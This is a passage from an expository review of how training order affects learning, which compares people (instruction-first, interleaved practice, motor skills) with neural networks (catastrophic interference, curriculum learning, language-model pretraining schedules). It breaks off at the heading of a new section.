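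The advantage of instruction first is more convincing, since it appeared in two randomised experiments that gave everyone the same lesson. Overload may not explain it, though. The instruction-first pupils spent their last 15 minutes practising the method they had just learned, while the others read about something else. In Kapur's lesson on standard deviation, by contrast, both groups finished with practice problems. Ashman and colleagues didn't measure mental effort, so their results fit a simpler explanation, that pupils get better at a calculation by practising it once they know how.

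Practice of this kind should help most with calculation. In *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving*, Loibl, Tillema and colleagues (2020) found that instruction first led to more fluent use of procedures, while delaying instruction did not by itself improve conceptual understanding. The light-bulb experiments also tested mostly near transfer. In one transfer problem, pupils compared electric fans using the same division and even the same numbers as in a bulb problem.

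Ashman and colleagues suggest that element interactivity could explain why earlier studies disagree. Students who solve problems first often do better on conceptual questions, which may have fewer interacting parts than calculations do. For example, to say what an equals sign means, a student only has to recall one idea. This explanation is plausible, but researchers would need to count the elements before seeing the results, or the theory could be made to fit almost any outcome. Researchers who varied complexity in an introductory chemistry experiment found no difference in conceptual knowledge between the two orders at either level of complexity.

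### Biology students and biochemistry students

If prior knowledge reduces element interactivity, then in the same lesson, instruction first should help beginners most and help students who know more less, or not at all. Productive failure predicts that both groups will do better with problem-solving first, especially on far transfer. *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?* (He, Fiorella and Lemons, 2025) tested these predictions with undergraduates at an American university.

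The topic was noncovalent interactions, the attractions between positively and negatively charged parts of molecules that help a protein keep its shape. For the instruction, students watched a video of about 26 minutes outside class. It explained where the charges come from, worked through three problems and compared the correct solutions with common student ideas. For the problem-solving, students worked alone in class for 25 minutes on a drawing of a protein. They had to predict how two changes to its amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) would affect one of the attractions, and explain why.

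Instruction-first students watched the video before this class, and problem-solving-first students watched it afterwards. Both groups then took a test with three near-transfer problems about changes to other proteins and three far-transfer problems about which of three amino acids would attract part of a drug.

The first experiment randomly assigned 367 introductory biology students to the two orders. The second did the same with 138 biochemistry students, who had already taken several chemistry courses. The median score on a 22-point test of background knowledge was 12 for the biology students and 16 for the biochemistry students. The average scores during and after the lesson were as follows.

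| Measure | Biology: problem-solving-first | Biology: instruction-first | Biochemistry: problem-solving-first | Biochemistry: instruction-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem in class (out of 16) | 0.93 | 2.72 | 2.66 | 6.64 |
| Quizzes during the video (out of 6) | 5.38 | 5.10 | 5.40 | 5.77 |
| Near transfer (out of 24) | 6.34 | 5.07 | 9.47 | 10.72 |
| Far transfer (out of 24) | 7.95 | 6.40 | 11.25 | 12.67 |

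On near transfer, the biology students did significantly better when problem-solving came first, while the biochemistry students did significantly better when instruction came first. Both effects were fairly small, roughly 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations. He and colleagues report no significant difference on far transfer in either experiment.

One of their far-transfer figures must be a misprint, however. For the biochemistry students, they report F(1,136) = 4.14 and p = .44, but that F corresponds to a p-value of about .04. The effect size they report agrees with the F, so the p-value is probably wrong. If so, instruction first had a significant advantage on far transfer among the biochemistry students too.

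Neither theory predicted this pattern. Productive failure can explain the biology students' results on near transfer, but not why the advantage reversed in the second experiment. Cognitive load theory can explain why the biochemistry students needed instruction first, because, as He and colleagues point out, even these students got fewer than half the marks and were still novices at this kind of problem. But by the same reasoning, the biology students should have needed instruction first even more, since they knew less.

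He and colleagues suggest that the biochemistry students thought they already knew how to solve the problem. They may have applied rules of thumb without noticing what they couldn't explain, and then paid less attention to the video. The biology students had less reason for confidence and may have been more open to finding out what they didn't know. This account fits the quiz scores during the video, which were higher for biology students who attempted the problem first but lower for biochemistry students who did. It also fits the earlier evidence that an attempt helps when students see that it has failed. But nobody measured the students' confidence, so this explanation is a guess.

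Prior knowledge may not be the cause of the reversal. He and colleagues randomly assigned students to the two orders, but not to the two courses. The biochemistry students had passed more courses and may also have differed in motivation, study habits or how seriously they took a video at home. In the first experiment, the problem-solving-first group had a weekend to watch the video, while in the second both groups had one day. Within each course, students' background test scores did not significantly predict which order suited them better, but the range of scores was too narrow for a strong test.

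Other studies of prior knowledge are inconclusive. He et al. cite a 47-participant experiment by Zhang and Sweller in which instruction first worked better for novices and less well for advanced students, as cognitive load theory predicts. In a large biology course, Chowrira et al. found that solving problems first worked better for students at every level, especially the weakest. However, they judged students' level by a midterm exam, which reflects effort as well as knowledge.

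A better test would teach the background chemistry to a random half of one class and then compare both orders in each half. Toh and Kapur did part of this in 2017 by giving some students the prerequisite knowledge before a problem-solving-first lesson. Those students learned no more than the others and were less engaged during the explanation that followed. But the study had no instruction-first group, so it couldn't show whether the extra knowledge changed which order worked better.

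## One task at a time or several mixed together

After learning several methods, students can practise them in different orders. In blocked practice, the mastery-first choice here, they finish the problems on one method before starting the next (AAABBBCCC). In interleaved practice, they work through the same problems in a mixed order (ABCBCACAB).

Students usually do better during blocked practice, but their performance can be a misleading sign of how much they have learned. Hartwig and Rohrer, in *Interleaved Practice Improves Mathematics Learning*, give the example of a page of problems that all use the Pythagorean theorem. A student knows which method to use before reading the first question, so never practises deciding when the theorem applies. On a mixed page, each problem needs a different method from the one before, so the student has to choose. Students make more mistakes on the mixed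 page, but they practise making a choice that exams also require.

Mixing also spreads the practice of each method over more days, which helps memory whether or not students have to choose a method. *The Effect of Interleaving Practice* (Taylor and Rohrer, 2010) separated the benefit of spacing from that of choosing a method by having children practise four kinds of mathematics problem in blocked or mixed order, with the same spacing in both. Mixing lowered their scores during practice but doubled them on a test a day later. Their errors suggested that mixing had made them better at matching each problem with the right procedure.

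### Trials in mathematics and physics

Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues randomly assigned 54 seventh-grade classes in Florida, with 787 students, to mostly mixed or mostly blocked worksheets (*A randomized controlled trial of interleaved mathematics practice*, 2019). Over about four months, both groups solved the same problems on expressions, inequalities, graphs and circles, and then did the same mixed review sheet. On an unannounced test a month later, the mixed group scored 61% and the blocked group 38%, an effect size of 0.83.

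The shared review sheet reduces the problem of recency, since every class practised all four topics shortly before the month-long wait. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service, reviewed the trial in 2020 and gave its design the highest of three ratings. But the trial changed spacing as well as mixing, because the blocked classes practised each topic in sessions that were closer together. Every teacher also reported that the mixed worksheets took longer, so extra time may explain some of the gain. The researchers wrote the test on topics the students had practised, so it measured near transfer at most.

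A broader trial has so far found a much smaller benefit. *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Matlen, 2026) reports preliminary results for 813 sixth- and seventh-graders in eight US school districts. Four weeks after the last assignment, the mixed-practice classes were ahead by 0.18 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. The gap between the two trials' results looks too large to be due to chance alone. Several differences could explain it, including the online platform and the planned full year of practice in Matlen's trial.

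*Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics* (Samani and Pan, 2021) compared mixed and blocked homework over eight weeks of a university course. Students then took two surprise tests with new and harder problems. Mixed practice led to median improvements of 50% on one test and 125% on the other, but students tended to believe they had learned less from it.

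Hartwig and Rohrer suggest mixing at least a third of the problems, but they don't recommend mixing all of them. They think some blocked practice is probably useful when students first meet a method. In Matlen's trial, students practised only topics their teachers had already covered. This kind of mixing follows instruction, so its benefits don't show whether students should attempt problems before being taught.

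### Remembering a movement and adapting it

Researchers who study physical skills test retention (still being able to do what one practised) separately from transfer (being able to do a variation one did not practise). In a classic experiment by Shea and Morgan, people learned three sequences for knocking down barriers. Those who practised one sequence at a time were faster during practice but slowest in a later test that mixed the sequences.

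Two meta-analyses have pooled the experiments that followed. *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) covered 54 studies of retention with 2,068 participants, and *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and Solarská, 2024) covered 34 studies of transfer with 1,421 participants. "Contextual interference" means the disruption caused by switching between tasks. The effect sizes below come from delayed tests, mostly a day or more after practice, and positive numbers mean mixing did better.

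| Studies included | Retention | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| All, without outliers | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Laboratory | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Applied settings, such as sports lessons | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.37 (not significant) |
| Participants under 18 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |

Mixing helped transfer nearly as much as retention, so its benefit isn't limited to remembering the practised movements. The results from applied experiments are much weaker, and removing two extreme results cut their transfer effect from 0.37 to 0.11. Laboratory tasks are often simple, such as pressing keys in a set order, and mixing several complicated movements may overload a learner. Age could also play a part. Of the 468 participants under 18 in the transfer studies, 393 were in applied experiments, which makes it hard to tell whether mixing works less well for young people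 or outside the laboratory.

The underlying studies are also poor. Czyż and colleagues rated none of the transfer studies as strong and only two as moderate. In *Advancing Contextual Interference*, Ammar, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) object that the two reviews left out several studies that found no benefit, and included others in which researchers had not checked whether the groups were equally skilled before practice. They see too little evidence to recommend mixed practice in sport. The two teams disagree less about sport than their exchange suggests, because Czyż and colleagues also describe the retention benefit in applied settings as almost negligible.

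### Why networks forget the first task

A neural network that learns one task and then another often loses the ability to do the first, because training on the second overwrites weights that the first task used. Researchers call this catastrophic interference. It differs from loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things.

A network with two weights can show how training on a second task undoes learning on the first. The network multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results. Task A has the inputs (1, 1) and the correct answer 2. If both weights start at zero, training raises each to 1. Task B has the inputs (1, 0) and the correct answer −1. The second weight is multiplied by 0, so training changes only the first, from 1 to −1. The network now gets task B right, but its answer to task A has fallen from 2 to 0.

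Weights of −1 and 3 would solve both tasks. The trainer can't find them by training on B alone, because the error on B is zero once the first weight reaches −1, whatever the second weight is. If the trainer alternates corrections for A and B, the weights settle at −1 and 3.

Blocking does no harm if the tasks don't overlap. Suppose task B had the inputs (1, −1) instead. Training on it would then raise one weight by as much as it lowered the other, so the answer to task A would stay at 2.

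### The same orders for people and networks

In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018), people learned by trial and error to sort pictures of trees according to two unrelated rules. Some practised one rule for a long stretch before the other (blocked training), while others switched between them. On a later test that mixed the rules at random, the blocked group did better. Standard deep networks, by contrast, forgot under blocked training and did better when the tasks were mixed.

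The human result seems to contradict the mathematics trials, perhaps because the learners faced different problems. The people sorting trees had to discover the rules, whereas mathematics students usually practise methods their teacher has explained. Mixing tasks may help people choose between methods they already know but make it harder to discover methods they haven't been taught. The timing of the test may also matter, since Habibi (2025) notes that the advantage of mixing shows up especially after a delay or a night's sleep.

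Menghi, Vigano' and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised two tasks in mixed order did worse when the tasks had similar underlying structures than when the structures differed (*Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*).

Similar tasks can also interfere when they come one after the other. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) had 305 people learn where imaginary plants grow on a circular dial. For each of six plants, participants marked the summer location and then the winter location, which was always the same angle away, for example 120° clockwise. A second task then introduced six new plants without announcement. Their rule was the same as before, or differed by 30° or by 180°. Finally, everyone returned to the first six plants and got no feedback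 on their winter answers. The researchers paired each person with a simple neural network that received the same trials in the same order.

People and networks both started the second task better when its rule was closer to the first. But a similar rule also interfered more with the first task. After the 30° change, the networks applied the new rule to the old plants, while after the 180° change they went back to the old rule without interference. People showed the same pattern less strongly. The networks used one internal representation for similar tasks, and learning the second task altered it. When the rules were opposite, the networks formed a separate representation for the second task, much as the inputs (1, −1) did not affect task A in the two-weight example.

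Of the 80 people who learned a second rule 30° from the first, 38 then applied it to the old plants and 42 went back to the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the first group "lumpers" and the second "splitters". Lumpers forgot more but also generalized better. The first task had included one plant whose winter location was never revealed, and lumpers placed it with an accuracy of 0.81, against 0.69 for splitters, on a scale where random guessing would give 0.5. Splitters were better at remembering the summer locations, which no rule predicted. The researchers reproduced both profiles in networks by changing only the size of the starting weights.

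This experiment weakens the common claim that people avoid the interference seen in networks. It doesn't compare blocking with mixing, because everyone learned the tasks one after the other.

### A bad sequence designed on a network

In *Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks* (2025), Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues designed a training sequence to disrupt a very small network, then tried it on people judging moving dots. The correct key depended on the combination of color and direction. For example, people had to press one key for yellow dots moving up or blue dots moving down, and the other key for yellow dots moving down or blue dots moving up.

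The bad sequence began mostly with one color and shifted gradually to the other. Direction alone gives the right answer when the dots are yellow but the wrong answer every time they are blue. For some participants, the researchers split the trials by direction instead of color. The other sequences went from easy to hard trials, shuffled those trials, or used only hard ones.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulated networks on each sequence and assigned 50 people to each. The people had 100 practice trials and then 16 hard test trials. The table gives the percentage of learners who scored above 65%.

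| Sequence | Networks, end of practice | Networks, test | People, end of practice | People, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 11.62 | 11.46 | 72 | 60 |
| Shuffled | 18.96 | 1.07 | 46 | 40 |
| All hard | 0 | 0 | 24 | 30 |
| Split (the bad sequence) | 99.97 | 0 | 63 | 16 |

With the split sequence, both people and networks scored well in practice but poorly on the test. They would score this way if they remembered only the rule for the last color, which gives the right key on half the test trials. But the rankings for people and networks agreed only in part. Networks did clearly better after shuffled trials than after hard ones, while the difference was not significant in people. People also did not do significantly worse after the split sequence than after hard trials alone.

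Networks that began with the split sequence still did no better than chance after a thousand times as much further training, all of it on hard trials. By then, networks that began with shuffled or hard trials had caught up with the easy-to-hard group. The human session lasted about five minutes, so nobody knows whether people would have recovered with more training.

Strittmatter and colleagues argue that the dots contrast with the tree experiment because they were a single task, whose two halves learners had to combine, while the trees involved two independent tasks. This is plausible, but the distinction isn't sharp. A person could treat color as a signal for which of two direction rules to apply, which would make the dots a lot like two tasks.

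Teaching parts separately works only if the learner can combine them later, and people may be better at this than standard networks. Strittmatter and colleagues cite a 2022 study of curricula by Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, in which people quickly applied what they knew in new settings where standard networks failed. More advanced networks came close to human performance, especially with structured training.

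### What carries over from people to networks

A finding about training order in people should hold in a network if it has the same cause in both. Mixing tasks helps mathematics students partly because they have to choose a method, whereas it helps a network mainly by preventing one task from overwriting another. Both often benefit from mixing, but this is weak evidence that they learn alike. They are most likely to differ when they learn one task at a time, because a standard network has nothing to protect the first task while it trains on the second.

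Researchers can build a neural network that responds to training order as people do. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2023) describes one with signals that indicate the current task and fade gradually. When tasks alternate quickly, traces of the previous task's signal remain, and the network partly mixes up the two rules. In a long block of one task, those traces have time to fade. The model matched the performance of people trained in either order.

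The closest matches between people and networks come from very simple networks. Holton and colleagues mostly used networks without the nonlinear steps that modern systems rely on, and the dot-judging network had only four hidden units. In earlier work on a similar task, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that an easy-to-hard sequence helped small networks but made no significant difference to a deep one. Results from classrooms, or even from people and small networks together, therefore justify testing a training order on a large network, but not expecting the same outcome.

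## From easy examples to hard ones in neural networks

Many teachers start with easy examples and work up to hard ones, and machine learning researchers have long tried the same order on neural networks. The term "curriculum learning" usually refers to this order. It could make a network learn faster, make it more accurate on the kind of data it trained on, or improve its behavior in situations unlike any in training. Most experiments measure learning speed or accuracy on familiar data, and a gain in either is weak evidence of better behavior in new situations.

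### Difficulty, pacing and a target

To order examples from easy to hard, a trainer needs a difficulty score and a pacing rule. The score measures how hard each example is, such as by the number of steps needed to solve it. The pacing rule sets the mix of difficulties at each point in training, either on a fixed schedule or in response to the network's progress.

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let P(z) be the target distribution, meaning how often each example z occurs in the data the network should finally handle. Training moves through stages λ from 0 to 1. At each stage, every example has a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1, and the trainer draws examples from

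Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z).

The sequence is a curriculum if no weight ever falls, the examples become more varied (the entropy of Q_λ rises), and every weight is 1 at the end, so that Q₁ = P. Training therefore adds hard examples while keeping the easy ones.

Many later experiments sort the data from easiest to hardest. This doesn't fit the original definition, because training ends on the hardest examples alone. A network may then do well on hard test problems just because similar ones came last in training.

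Bengio and colleagues expected a curriculum to speed up training and lead to better final solutions. The loss landscape of a deep network has many valleys, and training usually ends in one near its path. Easy examples are supposed to make the landscape smoother, so that a good valley is easier to find. The network can then follow that valley as harder examples restore the full landscape. Mathematicians call this a continuation method.

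Later tests supported the first expectation better than the second. In image experiments, Weinshall and colleagues found that easy-first training always sped up learning, especially at the start, but improved final accuracy only sometimes, mostly when the task was hard or the network small. Wu and colleagues compared thousands of orderings and found that their random-order control did as well as the real curricula on standard benchmarks. Easy-first order helped when training time was short or the data were noisy, but hard-first order did not. A faster start is enough to explain the benefit with short training. With noisy data, part of the benefit may come from delaying wrongly labeled examples, which the difficulty score could rate as hard.

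### Finding a few hidden bits

Theorists can work out exactly why an easy start helps in at least one problem, called learning a parity. Suppose a network receives strings of 100 bits and has to determine whether the number of 1s in five particular positions is odd, without being given the positions.

If every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, no single bit gives a clue to the answer. Even someone who knew that position 12 counted, and saw a 1 there, would find the answer odd exactly half the time, because the other four bits are still random. There are about 75 million ways to choose five positions out of 100, and a wrong choice predicts the answer no better than guessing, whether it includes four of the right positions or none. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) explain in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that this makes parities hard for any method that improves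 by small steps, such as gradient descent. Specialised algorithms can learn them efficiently, so the difficulty comes from the training method as much as from the problem.

Sparse strings, which contain few 1s, make the relevant positions visible. Let each bit be 1 with probability p, and let k positions count. If one of these holds a 1, the answer is odd whenever the other k − 1 contain an even number of 1s. The probability of that is

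½ [1 + (1 − 2p)^(k−1)].

If the position holds a 0, the plus sign becomes a minus. Changing a relevant bit from 0 to 1 therefore shifts the chance of an odd answer by (1 − 2p)^(k−1), while changing an irrelevant bit has no effect. For five hidden positions, the chances of an odd answer are as follows.

| Share of 1s in the strings | A relevant bit is 1 | A relevant bit is 0 | An irrelevant bit is 0 or 1 |
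|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 17% | 20% |

On sparse strings, each relevant bit correlates with the answer by itself, so gradient descent can find each one without having to find all five at once.

The network still needs to train on dense strings afterwards. When only 5% of bits are 1s, two relevant bits are rarely 1 together, so the rule "odd if any relevant bit is 1" is right about 98% of the time. On dense strings, the same rule is right only 53% of the time. A network trained only on sparse strings could therefore be nearly perfect on them and fail badly on dense ones. Training on dense strings can then correct the rule quickly, because the network now has to learn a rule over five positions instead of 100.

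In 2023, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi proved that, under certain conditions, a two-layer network learns a parity from a mixture of sparse and dense strings in fewer steps if it trains on the sparse ones first than if it trains on the same mixture in random order. The theorem is about learning speed rather than behavior in new situations, since both orders include dense strings and neither network faces an unfamiliar kind of input at the end.

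*Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes a curriculum that makes the answer easier to reach instead of simplifying the input. The model first learns to write out k intermediate results, the last of which is the parity. The trainer then removes the intermediate results one at a time, starting with the first, until the model has to produce the parity directly.

### Why very large networks gain little

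Easy examples help surprisingly little in most deep learning experiments, given how much they can help in theory. In *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the size of modern networks. They analysed a noisy version of the two-bit parity problem. The data form four clusters, with opposite clusters belonging to the same class. Only two of the many input dimensions separate the clusters, and the rest are irrelevant.

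A two-layer network needs at least four hidden neurons to solve this, one for each cluster. With exactly four, two may start out moving toward the same cluster and leave another uncovered, and training often can't correct this. If each neuron were assigned to a cluster at random, four neurons would cover all the clusters 9% of the time, ten would do so 78% of the time, and sixteen 96%. A large network is therefore likely to contain a good solution from the start. This is a version of the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, with each extra neuron adding another chance to cover a missing cluster.

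A curriculum can improve a small network's chances in another way. In the easy examples, the clusters lay up to three times as far from the center, so they stood out more from the noise. The researchers put these examples in the first tenth of training and gradually reduced the distance to normal. A control network received the same examples in random order.

With four neurons and moderate noise, the curriculum led to lower final error and covered more clusters. With heavy noise, neither order worked. With very little noise, the curriculum was faster but ended up covering slightly fewer clusters, because the strong early signal pushed neurons into the nearest solution, even when it was a bad one that random fluctuations might otherwise have helped them escape.

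The curriculum's advantage in final performance faded as the number of neurons rose from 4 to 256, since the largest networks covered the clusters regardless of training order. Longer training removed the curriculum's speed advantage. But the smaller networks could still end up performing better after a curriculum, even when only 1,000 of a million training examples were easy. In those networks, the order changed which solution training reached.

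Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found a similar pattern in images. In one experiment, networks classified pictures of clothing, half of them obscured by noise. The benefit of seeing the clear pictures first grew as the layers widened to 100 neurons, then shrank as they widened further. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the curriculum ended with only noisy pictures and the test used noisy pictures too. In a second experiment, the curriculum ended with the whole training set, and its advantage again shrank in larger networks.

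The theory fits the weak results in deep learning well, but the researchers only conjecture that it holds beyond the cases they studied. They acknowledge that curricula sometimes help very large language models, and suggest that those models may still be small relative to the difficulty of their tasks. That may be true, but without an independent way to tell when a network is large enough, one could dismiss any exception by saying the network was too small.

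### Learning the parts before the whole

The theory concerns easier versions of one task. A curriculum might help more when the easy material consists of parts that a harder task combines. Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, using tasks that each combine a logical, a sensory and a motor rule. For example, a task might be to press with the left middle finger if both of two stimuli are red. There are four rules of each type, which makes 64 possible tasks.

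The researchers trained small networks on basic operations with one rule, such as telling red from blue, or on simple tasks with two rules. Training continued until each network reached 99% accuracy, so this was a strictly mastery-first curriculum. They then tested the networks on the full tasks, which none had practised. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Training before the test | Accuracy on the full tasks |
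|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Basic operations | 31.5% |
| Simple tasks | 70.6% |
| Basic operations, then simple tasks | 92.2% |
| Simple tasks, then basic operations | About chance |

This is an out-of-distribution gain, since the networks were tested on combinations of rules that were not in their training. The networks that generalized better also had more orderly internal representations. In these networks, switching the logical rule from "both" to "either" changed hidden-neuron activity in much the same direction regardless of the sensory rule.

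The collapse after the reverse order is harder to interpret. Ito and colleagues mixed the tasks within each stage to prevent forgetting, but not across the two stages, so a network that finished on one-rule operations may have overwritten what it had learned about combining rules. Its final score was close to that of a network that had practised only basic operations, which is what such forgetting would produce. If both orders had ended with the same mixture of basic and simple tasks, the experiment could have shown whether learning the parts first matters in itself.

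Networks could also learn to combine the rules without a curriculum. When Ito and colleagues trained a new network directly on 60 of the 64 full tasks, it scored 96% on the other four, but this took up to 4.23 times as many training examples as the two-stage curriculum.

When a network adds two binary numbers, each digit of the answer depends on the carry from the digit to its right. *Target Curricula via Selection of Minimum Feature Sets* (2017) varied the order in which networks learned these digits. The exact easy-to-hard order improved test accuracy most, and the reverse order lowered it by about as much. Random orders made no difference on average. The networks were tested on the same kind of sums they were trained on, so these results don't show how training order affects behavior in new situations.

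### Ordering a language model's training text

It is much less obvious which parts of ordinary text a language model should learn first. Campos (2021) tried a variety of linguistic orderings in *Curriculum learning for language modeling* and found no compelling evidence that they helped.

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, reported better results from more than 200 training runs. In their main experiments, they trained a model with 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. They scored each text on six measures of difficulty, including length, readability, variety of vocabulary and how much a program could compress it. They tested the models on eight benchmarks of common sense, reading and general knowledge.

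Their best-known result is that curricula needed 18 to 45% fewer steps to reach the performance of a model trained on shuffled text. The 45% figure slightly overstates the saving, because it is for reaching 99.5% of the shuffled model's best score. The largest saving for matching that score in full was 41.7%. These figures come from the more successful combinations of difficulty measure and schedule. Some others did no better than shuffling, and models that finished on the least predictable text got worse toward the end, perhaps because much of that text was of poor quality.

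Part of the saving came from which texts the models received early on rather than from their order. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the early portion of a successful curriculum, models trained on it still beat the ordinary baseline but did worse than models that received the same texts in order. Some schedules also changed the overall mix of easy and hard texts. For example, one "quadratic" schedule took about a quarter of its tokens from the hardest tenth of the texts, while random sampling would take a tenth.

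A second experiment tested whether the benefit lasts. Models trained first on either ordered or shuffled text, then on the same 10 billion further tokens in random order. When the early text was ordered by variety of vocabulary, the final score was 3.5% higher than the baseline if training continued from the best saved version of the model, and 2.6% higher if it continued from the last one. The 2.6% figure is safer because the best version is chosen by its benchmark scores. In a longer run of 100 billion tokens, the advantage was about 3.1%. Both groups finished on the same shuffled text, so the gain can't easily be explained by what the models saw most recently. This is good evidence that early training order can have a lasting effect on a language model's abilities, but the benchmarks weren't designed to test situations missing from the training text.

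Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, trained for much longer, using 300 billion tokens for each model. The models had 14 million to 1 billion parameters. Every run used the same texts, either shuffled or sorted by word frequency, the age at which people learn the words, or the variety of verbs. They tested particular grammar skills by checking whether a model preferred a correct sentence to a similar incorrect one.

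Training order hardly changed most skills. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points at telling grammatical sentences such as "Ana found the key that Ben lost" from ungrammatical ones such as "Ana found what Ben lost the key". Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy by about 14 points on phrases such as "at least five" and "more than five", which can't always replace each other. Sorting by the age at which people learn words had no consistent effect. These figures are averages over models with up to 410 million parameters. The benefit from verb variety was largest in the smallest models and absent at 410 million.

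When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety order in a small model, much of the advantage disappeared, so the direction of the sorting mattered. However, sorting by any of these scores also changed the kinds of text in each stage of training. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put more computer code early and more web pages late. Code contains few sentences that show how quantifiers work, so this change might explain the harm to quantifiers better than word difficulty does.

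The two studies differ on whether the effects survive in larger models. Zhang and colleagues still found gains at 1 and 3 billion parameters, while Elgaar and Amiri saw most differences narrow by 410 million. Training length may explain part of this, since an early advantage has much more time to disappear in a longer run. Zhang and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter in their main runs, whereas Elgaar and Amiri trained their 410-million-parameter models on more than 700. The learning rate may be another reason.

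### Does a falling learning rate hide the benefit?

A falling learning rate weakens the effect of the text that comes last. Luo and colleagues sorted text from low to high quality, so the model trained on the best text as their standard schedule lowered the learning rate to one three-hundredth of its peak.

Their benchmark averages show how much of the benefit the learning-rate schedule can hide and why a constant rate can exaggerate it. With the constant rate, they averaged the last six saved versions of the model to reduce noise.

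| Learning rate | Shuffled text | Sorted text |
|---|---|---|
| Constant for most of training, then falling almost to zero | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant throughout, with averaging | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Sorting the training text raised the score by about a point when the learning rate was constant, but gave no gain when the rate fell during training. The constant rate also lowered the score of models trained on shuffled text by 0.62, so more than half of that point only made up for a worse schedule. Sorted text with a constant rate scored 0.39 higher than the best ordinary setup, which was shuffled text with a falling rate. The gain was larger when the rate decreased more gently, to about a third of its peak.

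This is a reason for caution about the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose main experiments used a fixed learning rate. Ordered text beat shuffled text at that rate, but it might not beat shuffled text with a well-chosen falling rate. We also can't assume that the findings on quality apply to difficulty. Good text has an obvious benefit late in training, but hard text may be no more useful than easy text.

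Other experiments with high-quality data late in training support the same conclusion. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes four runs, with and without a larger share of curated text in the last tenth of training. The best score came from adding this text while the learning rate was falling after a long constant phase. When the learning rate had been falling smoothly throughout training, adding the same text slightly lowered the score. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, the best results in all 19 comparisons came from keeping the learning rate high after mathematical text entered the mixture, then lowering it only during the last 10 to 40% of the training that remained.

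A trainer can also test for the best point in training to place high-quality data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* describes running a finished model over its training data, in the original order, to see where its error is lowest. In new runs, placing high-quality data at that point led to the lowest final error. All of these experiments measure how well a model learns the text its trainers care about, not whether it can handle problems harder than any it was trained on.

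### Problems harder than any in training

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) ran that test in post-training, using language models that had already learned from large amounts of text. They generated problems whose difficulty could be measured by counting. In one set, they counted arithmetic steps, each building on the result before it, as when Ben has two more apples than Ana and Cy has three fewer than Ben. The models trained on problems with 1 to 5 steps and were tested on problems with 6 to 18. A second set of arithmetic problems varied the number of quantities to combine in a single inference. A third used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The models trained on puzzles with 3 to 6 characters and were tested on puzzles with 7 to 10.

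The researchers compared random order with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, always with the same number of updates. They used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table gives the models' accuracy, after reinforcement learning, on arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps, more than twice as many steps as the training problems had.

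| Model | Before post-training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 69% | 75% | 76% |

Practice improved the models' performance on longer problems, in some cases enormously, but the order of practice made almost no difference. The same was true for the other problem sets and schedules, and order hardly changed the length of the models' answers. The training method mattered much more. Reinforcement learning generally helped with harder problems if a model could already solve some of them, while supervised fine-tuning sometimes left models worse at them than before any post-training.

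The easy-to-hard schedule did no better than random order, even though it finished on the hardest training problems, which were the most like those in the test. That advantage makes the result more convincing. Mordig and colleagues suggest that models that learn surface patterns instead of the underlying rules would gain little from a careful order.

Their result may also differ from Ito's because the models started with different knowledge. The small networks in Ito's experiment didn't know the rules at the start, so they learned something new in the first stage. Language models have usually seen simple arithmetic in pretraining. The smallest Llama model already solved 95% of the one-step problems before the experiment, so it had little left to learn from an easy first stage. A stronger test would use basic operations that a model had never seen, and end every schedule with the same mixture.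 It would also track progress during training, since Mordig and colleagues note that a curriculum might speed up learning without changing the final accuracy.

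## How early training limits what is learned later

An early phase of training can make a network worse at learning from a later one. This is separate from catastrophic interference, which damages what a network has already learned. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a network's ability to learn can decline: loss of trainability, where it can no longer fit new training data well, and loss of generalizability, where it still fits the new data but does worse on examples it hasn't seen.

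### Blurred pictures first

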